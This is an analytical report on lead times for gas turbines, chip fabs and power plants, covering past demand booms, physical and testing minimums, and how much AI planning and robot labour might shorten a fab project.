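Turbine makers best remember the swing in demand that began in the late 1990s, when American states were opening their electricity markets to competition and independent developers rushed to build gas plants. *Footnote to History* (Jaeger and Owen, 2011) describes manufacturers rationing shop space and demanding reservation agreements with non-refundable deposits, much as they do now. Annual sales passed 60 GW, compared with a peak of 9 to 10 GW in the previous wave, in the 1980s. Jaeger and Owen suspect that developers had fabricated some of the reasons for the boom.

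By 2001, developers planned to add 380 GW of power plants to the 750 GW already in the US, according to Sansom and Schaal's *Why it happened?* Demand was growing at 2 to 3% a year, so it would have taken 14 to 21 years to catch up with the new capacity, unless many old plants closed. In October 2001 the US financial regulator announced an investigation of the energy trader Enron. Within six months, developers had dropped almost a quarter of the planned capacity. Platt, in *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries*, also blames high gas prices, too many plants in places such as Texas, and the withdrawal of credit by lenders who had helped finance the boom.

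GE sold 362 large gas turbines in 2002 and 208 in 2003, a fall of 43%. Operating profit at its energy division fell from $6.3 billion to $4.1 billion, which was still 2.6 times its 1999 level. GE's accounts therefore don't support Patel and Dean's claim that the overcapacity almost bankrupted manufacturers. Deposits and cancellation terms helped protect GE's profit, as fees from customers who cancelled brought in $0.9 billion in 2002 and $0.6 billion in 2003, after costs.

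GE's worst losses came much later. In October 2018 it said it expected to write down the value of its power business by about $23 billion. Power Magazine's *Financial and Gas Turbine Blade Troubles Plague GE Power* (2019) reports that GE had been slow to accept that the market for new plants was shrinking to 25 to 30 GW a year. It had also paid $10.1 billion for the power and grid businesses of the French company Alstom, which then did badly, and blades in its newest turbine model were wearing out early. The write-down was an accounting charge for past acquisitions, so it doesn't measure the cost of empty factories. But GE also cut 10,000 jobs in its power business in 2018 and set out to shrink its sites by 30%. Scott Strazik, who later became chief executive of GE Vernova, took over the gas business that November, so he has dealt with the effects of overexpansion firsthand.

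Gas turbine orders have returned to the level of the last boom, and waits are about five years. Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, reports that orders passed 100 GW in 2025, the second-highest total on record, while manufacturers plan to raise capacity by only about 30% by 2030. But Luckow also expects the world's yearly additions of gas plants to peak at 96 GW in 2030 and then settle at around 60 GW, which today's factories could roughly supply. If that forecast is right, a manufacturer that doubled its capacity would have half of it idle in the 2030s.

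### Intel's fabs

Intel shows how quickly such a judgement can go out of date. In July 2025 its new chief executive told employees that the company had invested "too much, too soon – without adequate demand" (Tan (2025), *Steps in the Right Direction*). He cancelled planned plants in Germany and Poland, slowed construction in Ohio further, and made investment in 14A, Intel's next generation of chip technology, depend on confirmed customer commitments. The Stack's *New Intel CEO kills off 50 billion in global projects* puts the cost of the German fab at €40 billion. The government would have paid €10 billion of that, which was evidently not enough to make up for the missing customers.

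Three months later, Intel could not make enough chips. HotHardware's *Intel Rides AI Wave To Strong Q3 Earnings* quotes its finance chief saying that demand was outpacing supply and would keep doing so into 2026. In July 2026, Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, raised planned capital spending for the year to more than $20 billion, with much more to follow in 2027. They had also fully committed to producing 14A chips in high volume in 2028, citing "encouraging external customer progress" and demand for Intel's own products. That sounds weaker than the confirmed commitments Tan had asked for a year earlier.

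The cancelled German and Polish plants were due to start production in 2027, so cancelling them could not have caused the shortage in 2025 and 2026. Some of the first shortages were in chips made with older technology, according to TrendForce's *Intel Flags CPU Shortages on Intel 10 and 7 Nodes* (2025). *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reports three more recent causes: slow production with too many faulty chips, a shortage of packaging materials, and an explosion that killed two workers at a plant in Israel.

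The cancellations may still hurt Intel. Li (2026) reports in *英特尔盘后大跌23%，第四季度业绩指引低于预期* that Intel expects server processors to remain scarce through 2027 and into 2028, and the German fab might have been producing by then. The Ohio fab, first due in 2025, could have helped sooner if Intel had kept to its plan and had a manufacturing process that worked well. To decide on a fab in mid-2025, Intel needed a demand forecast for about 2029, but its view of demand changed within three months.

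### Does AI's growth slow itself down?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that similar caution would slow the growth of computing power for AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. The returns on much more computing power are uncertain and the costs are enormous, so investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They will scale up in steps of perhaps ten times.
2. After each step, they wait until the new AI systems are in use and earning money before they decide on the next.
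3. Larger steps need slower kinds of construction. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time, counted from planning a new AI model to deploying it.
4. Investors therefore wait longer for evidence at every step, and growth slows.

The estimates behind the third premise depend on what a single AI company has to buy or build at each scale:

| What the company needs | Its investment in computing | Estimated lead time |
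|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay that to about 2035. A simpler calculation gives a shorter delay. At 2.2 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the next tenfold increase takes 3.9 years and the one after that takes 4.9, growth slows to 1.8 times a year and then 1.6, and OpenAI reaches a trillion dollars' worth around 2033. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on how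 the delays add up, and Epoch AI says the effect could be half as large.

Epoch AI also raises several objections. Better benchmarks could show investors what a system is worth before anyone deploys it. Builders can shorten lead times, as xAI did, and start on permits before the funding is in place. Automation might speed up construction, although Epoch AI calls this very speculative. AI companies could also take computing power from other uses, which would let them keep increasing the amount they use for training about fivefold a year for another year or two. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown.

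By late 2026, the evidence supported the claim about lead times better than the claim about cautious investors. The three largest data centres took 16 to 29 months to go from land clearing to 1 GW of capacity, while the first phase of Colossus took four months. But investors have not waited for each step to pay off before funding the next. Patel and Dean estimate that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were spending about five times their revenue on computing capacity, much of it through Amazon and Microsoft. TSMC's 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion is about double its yearly average over the previous five years, and its forecast of the equipment it needs nearly doubled in about six months.

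The table is based on one company's spending, but all the large AI companies buy chips from the same few fabs. Together they needed new fabs well before any one of them had $300 billion to spend, and TSMC is now building or expanding 18 or 19 plants at once. The four-to-five-year wait therefore starts earlier, but AI companies avoid part of it when they can use a fab that TSMC started three years ago. If TSMC underestimated demand, the growth of computing power will slow even if every investor is eager to continue.

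### Paying to shorten the wait

A slot reservation moves one buyer up the queue but makes another wait longer. To shorten the queue, buyers have to persuade the supplier to expand, and AI companies can afford to pay a lot for that. Patel and Dean estimate that power generation makes up about 7% of a data centre's cost and chips 60 to 70%, so paying double for generation would raise the total cost by about 7%. If the chips lose their value over three years, as they assume, leaving them idle costs nearly 2% of the total every month, so paying double is worth it if the power arrives at least four months earlier.

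High prices also make a new factory less risky for the supplier. If the $600 million parts factory earned $200 million a year instead of $100 million, it would pay for itself three years after opening instead of six. Cash paid in advance is safer still, because the supplier keeps it if demand collapses. But a deposit on a single order protects the supplier only against losing that order, and a new factory needs orders for years.

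Chip companies have begun to pay for their suppliers' substrate factories. Substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine, are scarce. Second Order by TKN's *Semiconductors Stack* (2026) cites a Korean press report that Nvidia and Tesla will put about $2.8 billion into new substrate lines at Samsung Electro-Mechanics. It also cites industry talk in Taiwan that Intel, Nvidia and AMD have paid substrate makers there more than NT$100 billion in deposits. If the talk is accurate, the deposits would cover over 60% of the NT$161 billion in new plants those makers have announced this year.

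Substrate makers are still short of a special glass cloth. One Taiwanese maker estimates the shortage at 5 to 15% and expects it to widen in 2027. The companies that weave the cloth are also unsure how long demand will last, so someone else may have to pay for their factories too.

Governments can take on risks that no single customer will accept. With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the bank if the borrower fails, so the bank can lend earlier and at a lower rate. The US Department of Energy guaranteed about $12 billion of loans for the Vogtle reactors, which made them cheaper to finance but couldn't make the parts arrive on time. With a purchase guarantee, the government promises to buy a factory's output for a number of years. This suits turbine and transformer makers better, since their main fear is having too few orders, but if the boom ends early, taxpayers pay for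 equipment that nobody needs. With Intel, the US government instead took a 10% stake, which gave the company money but no new customers.

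## Which steps have a minimum time set by physics or testing?

Physical processes and necessary tests account for perhaps 15 to 45% of the time TSMC took to build its first Arizona fab, and 10 to 20% of the time the Rabigh gas plant in Saudi Arabia is expected to take. The rest is queues, approvals, hesitation, and work that more people or better machines could do faster. Both ranges are rough because builders rarely record how much of each step was work and how much was waiting.

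A step can have a minimum time because of physical law, the method used, or the need to test something before relying on it. All three apply to concrete. Cement and water react at a rate that depends on the mix and the temperature. A contractor can shorten the wait by switching to a faster mix, or avoid it by bolting together slabs already cast in a factory. Engineers also traditionally confirm the concrete's strength by crushing a sample after 28 days. A new method can remove the wait for hardening, but testing time shrinks only if people accept more risk or find a quicker way to get the same evidence.

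### Hardening, drying and settling

Many steps in heavy construction are slow because heat or water has to travel through something thick. The time this takes grows with the square of the distance:

time ≈ (distance to the nearest surface)² ÷ diffusivity

Diffusivity measures how quickly heat or water spreads through a material. For heat in concrete, it is about a millionth of a square metre per second. At that rate, a foundation two metres thick that cools from both faces needs about 12 days to lose the heat released as the concrete hardens, and one four metres thick needs about 46. If the outside cools much faster than the middle, the block can crack. Dam builders shorten the distance heat must travel by burying pipes in the concrete and pumping cold water through them.

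| Step | What sets the clock | Usual time | Fastest demonstrated alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Cement reacting with water | About two-thirds of the 28-day strength after a week | Rapid-hardening cement, which can carry traffic within hours |
| Large steel forgings | Heating and cooling thick steel without cracking it | Several months from molten steel to finished part | Smaller forgings, welded together |
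| Drying a large transformer | Water leaving the insulation | One to two weeks in hot air and vacuum | A few days, using hot kerosene vapour |
| Soft clay under a heavy load | Water squeezing out of the clay | A decade or more for a thick layer | Weeks, using piles that reach firm ground |
| Furnace linings | Water leaving the lining without bursting it | Several days to two weeks | Blocks that a factory has already dried |
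| Sea transport | The speed of the ship | About four weeks from South Korea to Texas | A closer factory, or parts small enough to fly |

The 28-day concrete strength test delays projects by less than 28 days because builders keep working while the samples age. In the meantime, they estimate the strength from the concrete's temperature record or from samples they crush after a week. If the final result is too low, they may have to strengthen or demolish finished work.

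Heat takes only about a day to reach the middle of a steel shaft 1.5 metres thick, but heat treatment takes weeks because the mill has to warm and cool the piece slowly, hold it at temperature in between, and often repeat the cycle. Better methods have already removed some of this time. Large forgings used to spend weeks in a furnace so that dissolved hydrogen could escape, until mills learned to draw it out of the molten steel under vacuum. In 2024 Sheffield Forgemasters, a British company, used an electron beam to weld a full-size vessel for a small reactor in under 24 hours, a job that usually takes about a year.

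A transformer has to dry because moisture weakens its paper and board insulation and could let current jump through it. Workers then fill the tank with oil under vacuum and let the oil soak into the paper before the high-voltage tests. Large units usually travel without their oil, so crews repeat the filling and soaking on site, which takes a week or more.

Builders have the widest choice of methods when the ground is clay. Suppose a heavy building stands on ten metres of soft clay that can drain at the top and bottom, with a diffusivity of two square metres a year. The clay needs about 5² ÷ 2 = 12.5 years to finish most of its settling. Vertical drains about 1.5 metres apart give the water a much shorter path out and can reduce this to less than a year. Piles driven through the clay to firm ground remove the need to wait.

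Furnace linings have to be heated slowly, which mainly affects plants that make steel, cement and glass. If a damp lining heats too quickly, steam builds up inside and can blow it apart. Coke ovens, which make fuel for blast furnaces, take even longer to heat because their silica bricks expand unevenly as they warm. A new set takes two to three months to reach working temperature.

The sea route from Busan to Houston is about 9,700 nautical miles, or 27 days at 15 knots. Loading, waiting at the Panama Canal and slow road transport at the end can double that time. An EUV machine can be taken apart and flown, but a large gas turbine can weigh 300 tonnes or more, at least twice what the biggest cargo planes in service can lift.

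### Why a leading-edge wafer takes months

A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, machines add material, print a pattern on it through a mask, etch away what isn't needed, then clean and measure the wafer. In 2017 the average fab took 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best took 0.8, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. At those rates, a chip with 80 layers takes 80 to 120 days, or 64 in the best fabs. Fabs have become faster at making each layer, but the number of layers has grown even faster. The 6502, a processor from 1975, needed seven masks and spent two to eight weeks in the fab, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated.

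Three months is now a low estimate for how long the most advanced chips take to make, and four is probably closer. SemiAnalysis gives about three months for TSMC's 5-nanometre process and much longer for 3-nanometre. *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), from the chip equipment industry association SEMI, calculates that the average time has grown 14.8% a year since 2020, which would double it in five years. The highest figure, nearly six months, comes from Ishimaru of Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker that plans to compete on speed and so has a reason to make the usual time look long.

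Wafers spend most of that time waiting for a machine. In a post on the chip forum SemiWiki, jms_embedded estimates that processing takes roughly 5 to 16 hours per layer, or 17 to 53 days for 80 layers. In an example from INFICON's *FabTime Cycle Time Management Newsletter* (2026), wafers spent a total of 16 days at one group of cleaning machines, including 14.8 days queueing. INFICON sells software to fabs.

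The queues exist because fabs keep their expensive machines busy. Machines break down and wafers arrive unevenly, so a fab with little spare capacity takes a long time to clear each pile-up. A simple version of the relationship is

total time ÷ processing time ≈ 1 + V × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of capacity in use and V measures how irregular the flow is. Suppose processing takes 30 days and V is 0.25. At 90% of capacity a wafer takes about 98 days, and at 80% it takes 60. At 95%, a level that the industry passed during the recent chip shortage according to its American trade association, SIA (2022), a wafer would take 173 days. Going from 90% to 80% saves more than a month per wafer but costs a ninth of the fab's output, which is a bad bargain when customers are short of chips.

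A fab can speed up a few wafers without giving up that output by moving priority batches, called hot lots, to the front of each queue. INFICON's *New Metric* shows that in the simplest case this saves no time overall. If a hot lot needs two hours on a machine and goes ahead of two waiting lots, each of them waits two hours longer, and the average wait doesn't change. INFICON advises keeping hot lots below 5% of the wafers in process so that ordinary lots don't slow down too much.

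Rapidus wants to shorten the processing as well as the queues. Wafers usually travel in lots of 25, so a wafer that needs one minute under the scanner may wait 45 minutes for the rest of its lot. Rapidus uses machines that handle one wafer at a time at every step. Its targets are 50 days instead of the usual 120, and 15 days for priority "hot lots", according to van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*. The 15-day target is slightly below the 17-day lower estimate for processing 80 layers, so Rapidus would need faster steps and almost no waiting to meet it.

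The first batch of wafers entered the new fab on 16 June 2025 and had working transistors by 10 July, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025). That is 24 days, although the same article says 12. The wafers were prototypes for testing transistors and probably lacked much of the wiring that makes up many of a finished chip's layers.

### Learning from one batch to the next

A new fab can finish wafers long before enough of the chips on them work. Engineers find out why chips fail by running wafers, testing them, changing the recipe and running more. A small change at one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later, so engineers may not see the full effect of a correction until a new batch has gone through every step.

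If engineers need four rounds of this, one after another, the work takes 400 days at 100 days a round, or 120 days with hot lots that take 30 days each. A simulation that correctly rules out one bad recipe saves another 30 days by removing a round, but it doesn't make the other rounds faster. In practice the rounds overlap, because fabs start new wafers all the time and inspections along the way catch many faults early.

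Estimates of the total differ. The SIA said in 2021 that perfecting a process took around 24 weeks. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the time from a finished chip design to commercial yield at about a year for advanced chips and three to six months for older ones, and reports that Rapidus hopes to return to three to six months. TSMC's defect chart covers a longer period, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. Most of that period needn't delay the first sales, because a fab can sell working chips while it reduces defects.

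Simulation has helped most with the calculations around manufacturing. Nvidia, TSMC and the software company Synopsys reported making some mask calculations 40 to 60 times faster, but *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) points out that this doesn't speed up wafer processing. It also cites an industry analysis in which AI raised the throughput of some fab equipment by 3 to 5%. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) proposes using models to discard hopeless recipes before they take up months of cleanroom time. It studies light sensors, which are far simpler than leading-edge processors, so the method may not work as well for those processors.

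A company can also do much of the learning before its fab exists. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, Rapidus started from a process IBM had developed and sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany in 2023 and 2024, while its own fab was being built. TSMC's foreign fabs have the same advantage. Engineers still have to tune the new machines, but they run into fewer unfamiliar faults.

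### Tests before anyone trusts the plant

Some faults appear only after a machine has run for a while. The length of the test depends partly on how confident the owner wants to be. If failures happen at random, it takes about 3,000 hours of running without a failure to be 95% confident that a machine averages at least 1,000 hours between failures. Ten identical machines running at the same time can complete those hours in 300 hours, or about 12 days. But that test would miss a part that wears out after 5,000 hours, because none of the new machines would have run that long.

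Chipmakers shorten lifetime tests by making conditions harsher than normal use. A common test runs chips at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. For faults with a typical sensitivity to heat, this equals about nine years at 55 °C. The test can miss faults that heat doesn't accelerate.

In a gas plant, crews first circulate oil through the turbine's bearing system and filter out the dirt. A combined-cycle plant also needs its steam pipes cleaned, because a loose scrap of metal could wreck the steam turbine. Crews blow steam through the pipes at high speed until a polished metal plate held in the jet comes out with few enough dents. They then run the plant at increasing power, adjust the burners, trip the plant on purpose to check that it shuts down safely, and finish with a reliability run that may last from a few days to a month. Rabigh's gas turbines took about three months to go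 from first fire to commercial operation.

Physics limits how quickly a nuclear reactor can be brought to full power. Operators raise the power in stages, for example to 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and at each stage they measure how the reaction is spread through the core. Some of these measurements are valid only after xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, has settled, which takes about two days after each change of power. Four stages therefore take at least eight days. Chinese reactors then run at full power for 168 hours (seven days), which brings their minimum to about two weeks.

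Actual start-ups take longer because operators run many other tests and repair what fails. Vogtle 4 needed 11 weeks from first chain reaction to commercial operation. China's Zhangzhou 1 joined the grid on 28 November 2024 and entered commercial operation on 1 January 2025, less than five weeks later. Some tests are necessary only on the first reactor of a design, so later reactors can start up faster without being less safe.

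### Adding up the minimums

The totals below count only the time that materials and tests need. They assume all other work, including welding the pipes and carrying in the machines, takes no time, so no real project could match them. The wafer times follow from the figures above, while the others are rough estimates.

| Leading-edge fab | Minimum (months) |
|---|---|
| Hardening of the foundations and frame, floor by floor | 1–2 |
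| Flushing and leak-testing the water and gas systems, checking the cleanroom | 1–2 |
| Stabilising and testing the tools | 1–2 |
| Four successive batches of wafers, at 15 to 64 days each | 2–8.5 |
| Reliability test of the finished chips | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **6.5–16** |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took three to four years from groundbreaking to volume production, so the minimum is 14 to 44% of that time. The low end assumes that Rapidus reaches its 15-day target and that four batches are enough. A fab that copies a proven process might need only two.

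The fab table also excludes the time needed to build the tools. Assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months even without a queue. If the owner ordered it at groundbreaking, this could add as much as three months, and more if the mirrors hadn't been made yet.

For a gas plant, the foundations can harden while the turbine is still in the factory, so they don't appear in the total.

| Combined-cycle gas plant | Minimum (months) |
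|---|---|
| Cooling and heat-treating the large rotor parts | 2–4 |
| Balancing and testing the turbine in the factory | 0.5–1 |
| Transport by sea and road | 1–2 |
| Cleaning the oil system and steam pipes | 0.5–1 |
| Start-up tests and a reliability run | 0.5–1.5 |
| **Total** | **4.5–9.5** |

If Rabigh finishes on schedule, it will have taken 46 months from site preparation to full output, and the minimum set by physics or testing will be 10 to 21% of that. The share is even smaller for an owner who joins the turbine queue today. If a suitable turbine is already in stock, only transport, cleaning and testing remain, and the minimum falls to between 2 and 4.5 months. xAI's trailer-mounted generators in Memphis were close to this case.

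The minimum time is most uncertain for the fab, where it depends more on the number of batches than on any reaction rate. If engineers needed eight 64-day batches instead of four, the upper total would rise from 16 months to more than 24. For the gas plant, much of the minimum depends on present methods. A turbine factory near the site would eliminate most of the shipping time, and a rotor made of smaller pieces would spend less time in the furnace. Physical law probably requires only weeks, but nobody has built a large gas plant in a way that would test this.

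## How much time could AI planning and robot labour save on one project?

In a hypothetical project to build a new fab, which would normally take 38 months, AI planning might save about six months and robot labour another five. Both could remove far more work than that, but a fab can't start up before its tools arrive, and faster site work doesn't speed up their delivery. A real project's savings would depend on how quickly AI can obtain approvals and how quickly robots can build, and by late 2026 there were few measurements of either.

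The time saved also depends on who does the physical work. In the first case below, AI does all the design, planning and management while people build. In the second, AI does the same work but robots replace the people who build.

### A 38-month fab

Suppose a fab needs 12 months for approvals, 12 to build the structure, 10 to install the tools and 4 to qualify them for production. The owner orders the tools on the first day and they arrive in month 18. Normally the wait for tools causes no delay, because the building isn't ready until month 24. The whole project takes 12 + 12 + 10 + 4 = 38 months.

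Now suppose AI cuts the approvals to one month and robots halve the time for the structure and the installation. The stages alone would add up to 1 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 16 months. But the building is ready in month 7 and the tools still arrive in month 18, so the project takes

max(1 + 6, 18) + 5 + 4 = 27 months

| What changes | Building ready | Tools arrive | Fab finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | month 24 | month 18 | month 38 |
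| AI cuts approvals to 1 month, people build | month 13 | month 18 | month 32 |
| Robots halve structure and installation, approvals still take 12 months | month 18 | month 18 | month 27 |
| Both | month 7 | month 18 | month 27 |
| Both, but tools take two years | month 7 | month 24 | month 33 |
| Both, with tools already in stock | month 7 | by month 7 | month 16 |

With AI planning alone, the building is finished 11 months earlier but stands empty for five of those months. Adding robots saves another five months, all during installation.

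A project with robots but no faster approvals also finishes in month 27, because the building is ready just as the tools arrive. With robots, faster approvals therefore save no time if the tools are already on order. Many owners can't order that early, because their lenders want to see the permits first. If the order has to wait for approval, the ordinary project takes 44 months, one with robots alone takes 39, and one with robots and one-month approvals takes 28. Most of that 16-month saving comes from ordering the tools sooner.

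The example simplifies the deliveries. A fab's 2,000 or so tools arrive over many months, and crews can install the early ones while they wait for the rest. The schedule depends on when the last essential tool arrives.

### What AI has sped up so far

Most published figures on AI in planning describe a single task, and many come from the companies that make the software. The best official data on how long the work takes cover grid studies at PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern US. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives average times for the three phases of its first transition cycle. System impact studies, which test how new plants would affect the grid, took 120, 183 and 152 days. Facilities studies, in which engineers design the necessary upgrades, took 136 days in the second phase and 152 in the third. These times add up to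 743 days, but RMI's *PJM's Speed to Power Problem and How to Fix It* puts the whole cycle at 544 days, so the two kinds of study must have overlapped.

Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, has built PJM a tool called HyperQ that reads developers' applications and flags errors. It checks applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes instead of the usual weeks, according to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*. At the end of April 2026, PJM (2026) announced that it had received more than 800 applications and was using HyperQ to help review them. It began studying the projects five months later, on 28 September. Developers probably spent part of that time correcting their applications, which finding errors faster doesn't speed up.

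Tapestry makes larger claims about grid simulations. E&E News' *Google, PJM unveil AI plan to transform electric grid* reports that a planning tool tested in other countries made simulations 86% faster, turning weeks into minutes. Those figures don't match, since taking 86% off two weeks leaves about two days. Utility Dive reports that some planning tasks in Chile went from several days to a few hours. When Google and PJM's partnership began in April 2025, a PJM executive said it was too soon to tell how much the two-year process would speed up.

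The critical path puts a rough limit on how much time AI could save. Suppose AI did every system impact study at PJM 86% faster but didn't speed up the facilities studies. The first phase would shrink by 103 days. The second would shrink by only 47, because the facilities studies would still take 136 days, and the third wouldn't shrink at all. The total saving would be 150 days, or about five months. It would be less if engineers need the results of one study before they can finish the other.

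PJM expects to save more time by changing its rules. In November 2026 it proposed reviewing power plants and large consumers together. The proposal would cut the studies from two years to one, partly by making developers prove earlier that they are ready to build (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). PJM has asked federal regulators to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

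AI's effect on permits is harder to judge. In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that assembles the engineering and safety reports for nuclear licence applications, but it is unclear how much sooner a licence would arrive as a result. Even if AI had instantly done all the studies and writing for SunZia's second federal review, about five months of public comments and protests would have remained. Surveys of plants and animals may also have to wait for the right season, and AI makes it easier for opponents, too, to write objections and lawsuits.

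Approvals in one month would therefore usually require a change in the law or a site that was already approved. But the fab in the example doesn't need approvals that fast if people build it. If approvals take six months and the structure takes 12, the building is ready in month 18, when the tools arrive, and the fab is finished in month 32, the same as with one-month approvals.

American contractors expect AI to help mainly in the office. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis*, 67% of respondents expected a large effect on estimating and bidding, 66% on reviewing documents and contracts, and 62% on scheduling and planning. Results so far are mixed. *2026 AI Construction Trends*, from the software company Autodesk, found that just 32% of construction leaders had met or nearly met their AI goals. McKinsey's *How AI is reshaping the future of the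 AEC industry* says early adopters report productivity gains in design and modelling, but these self-reported gains don't show that any building opened sooner.

AI can also forecast delays. nPlan, a British company, trains its software on how similar tasks went in thousands of past projects, and claims its forecasts are "unattainable by human operators" (ITPro's *How tech is changing the construction industry*). If the forecasts are that good, managers could order parts earlier when they're likely to be late, or move a crew before it runs out of work. But a forecast saves time only if someone can still act on it, and a manager who learns that a turbine will be two years late usually can't do much.

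### Who would do the physical work?

A shortage of workers was the most common cause of delay in the contractors' survey. It had held up projects at 42% of firms, while late electrical equipment had done so at 29% and slow government approvals or inspections at 26%. Firms could name several causes, and the survey didn't measure how long each delay lasted, so we can't tell from these figures how much time extra workers would save. Electricians were the hardest to find. Of the firms with openings for them, 81% reported difficulty, and data centres have increased the competition to hire them.

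Fabs need some of the same workers. Major projects in Arizona and Ohio have reportedly run late because they lacked electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026, *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*).

The best-known forecast of a chip labour shortage mostly concerns the people who will run the fabs. In a July 2026 report, McKinsey, the industry group SEMI and the US National Science Foundation project that the American chip industry will be short of up to 157,000 workers by 2030 (Eastland and Smillie, in *Chip worker shortfall endangers US factory revival*). They expect the industry to need 189,000 more workers and find about 62,000, leaving a gap of 127,000, the lower end of their range (Quinn, in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*). The upper end probably excludes the roughly 31,000 workers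 that federally funded training should add.

| Workers | Needed by US chip industry, 2026–30 | Employers reporting difficulty hiring | What would relieve the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 104,000 | 73% | AI, for the work done at a desk |
| Computer scientists | 12,000 | 33% | AI |
| Technicians | 73,000 | 48% | Training, or robots |
| Electricians on building sites | not included | 81% (all construction) | Long training, or robots |

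If AI did all the work of the engineers and computer scientists, it would fill 116,000 of the 189,000 jobs, or 61%. The real share would be lower, because fab engineers also spend time with the machines. AI engineers would help most after a fab is built. Karsten and Koslosky cite a government survey in which employers said engineers new to the industry typically need another one to two years of training. A fab with experienced AI engineers from the start might ramp up sooner, and several American fabs are due to ramp up at the same time after 2027.

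Technicians are easier to train, and many short courses take two to eight weeks. A ten-day course in Arizona produced more graduates than employers were ready to hire, because the companies had slowed recruitment.

AI planning helps the building trades much less while people still do the work. AI could watch a worker through a camera and explain the next step, which would help beginners. But half the contractors in the survey said the available candidates lacked the necessary skills, certificates or licences, and an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Faster planning could make the shortage of skilled workers worse, because more projects would be ready to build at once.

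Robots could help, but there is little evidence yet of what they can do on a real site. ENR's column *AI in Construction Momentum Will Only Continue to Grow* describes significant improvement over 12 months but gives no measurements. In 2024 the American power company AES said a robot it had developed could install solar panels in half the usual time. Faster panel installation saves little time overall if the crews who drive the posts and mount the frames still work at the old pace.

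At fabs, earthmoving and concrete work are probably easier to automate than tool installation, because small errors matter less. But in the 38-month example, once approvals take a month, robots save time only during installation. That work is delicate, and TSMC could not find enough skilled people to do it in Arizona. An engineer who develops AI for chip production at a Samsung fab in the US points out that a robot could mistake one seal for another that looks almost the same and cause enormous losses. Fab owners would want months of testing before they let robots near their machines.

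### A gain of 20% or of ten times?

The Samsung engineer doubts that AI would make much difference to chip production in the next few years, even with robots. The world's capacity for leading-edge chips grows by 14% a year on industry projections. The engineer thinks AI that did all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise that growth rate by 20 to 30%, to about 17 or 18% a year, over two to three years. After three years, the world would have 8 to 11% more capacity than without the AI.

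One argument is that design and analysis don't hold fabs back. ASML can make only a limited number of EUV machines, and fabs take years to build. Engineers also have to learn from batches of wafers that can each take months, however quickly AI analyses the results. One engineer doubts that simulation could replace most of these batches, partly because some faults appear only at full production volume.

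Most of this is well supported, and the limit on tools is tighter than the engineer suggests. The engineer puts ASML's output at about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another, but ASML's annual reports show only 40 to 53 a year. The short time frame also supports the argument, because a fab started today would take 27 months even in the example with robots. Nearly all the new capacity of the next two years will therefore come from fabs already under construction.

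The 20 to 30% figure is much less well supported. The engineer calls it "ultimately a guess" and does not derive it from the limits on tools and wafers. The 14% baseline reflects what companies plan to build rather than a physical limit, and those plans change with demand, as TSMC's did in 2026. If AI makes chips more valuable, toolmakers could expand and raise growth, even if AI doesn't speed up any task.

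The engineer also dismisses robots too quickly, mainly because fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repair. That is true of a finished fab, but building one still takes thousands of people. The engineer adds that a shortage of technicians shouldn't be a lasting obstacle because training is quick, which seems right. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipping Away* (2023) projects that technicians will make up 39% of the industry's unfilled jobs in 2030. The engineer misreads this to mean that 39% of technician jobs may be vacant.

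Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a far larger number in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They argue that AI could raise physical output about tenfold while people still do the manual work:

1. AI coaching brings most workers up to the level of the best, which roughly doubles output. Studies find that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
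2. AI management brings most firms up to the level of the best, which roughly triples it.
3. Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move into manual work, which doubles it again.

Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10.

Direct evidence supports the first factor, though it is uncertain how much of the best workers' advantage comes from knowledge that AI could pass on rather than from strength or long practice. The second partly repeats the first, because successful firms tend to employ better workers. They may also have better machines and locations, which AI management can't copy straight away. Another researcher, Damon Binder, uses factory data to estimate how much of the gap between average and leading plants AI could close. His figures imply a gain of only about 12% in a typical manufacturing industry, far less than a tripling, though the two estimates don't measure quite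 the same thing, since Binder's counts output per unit of all inputs, including machines and materials.

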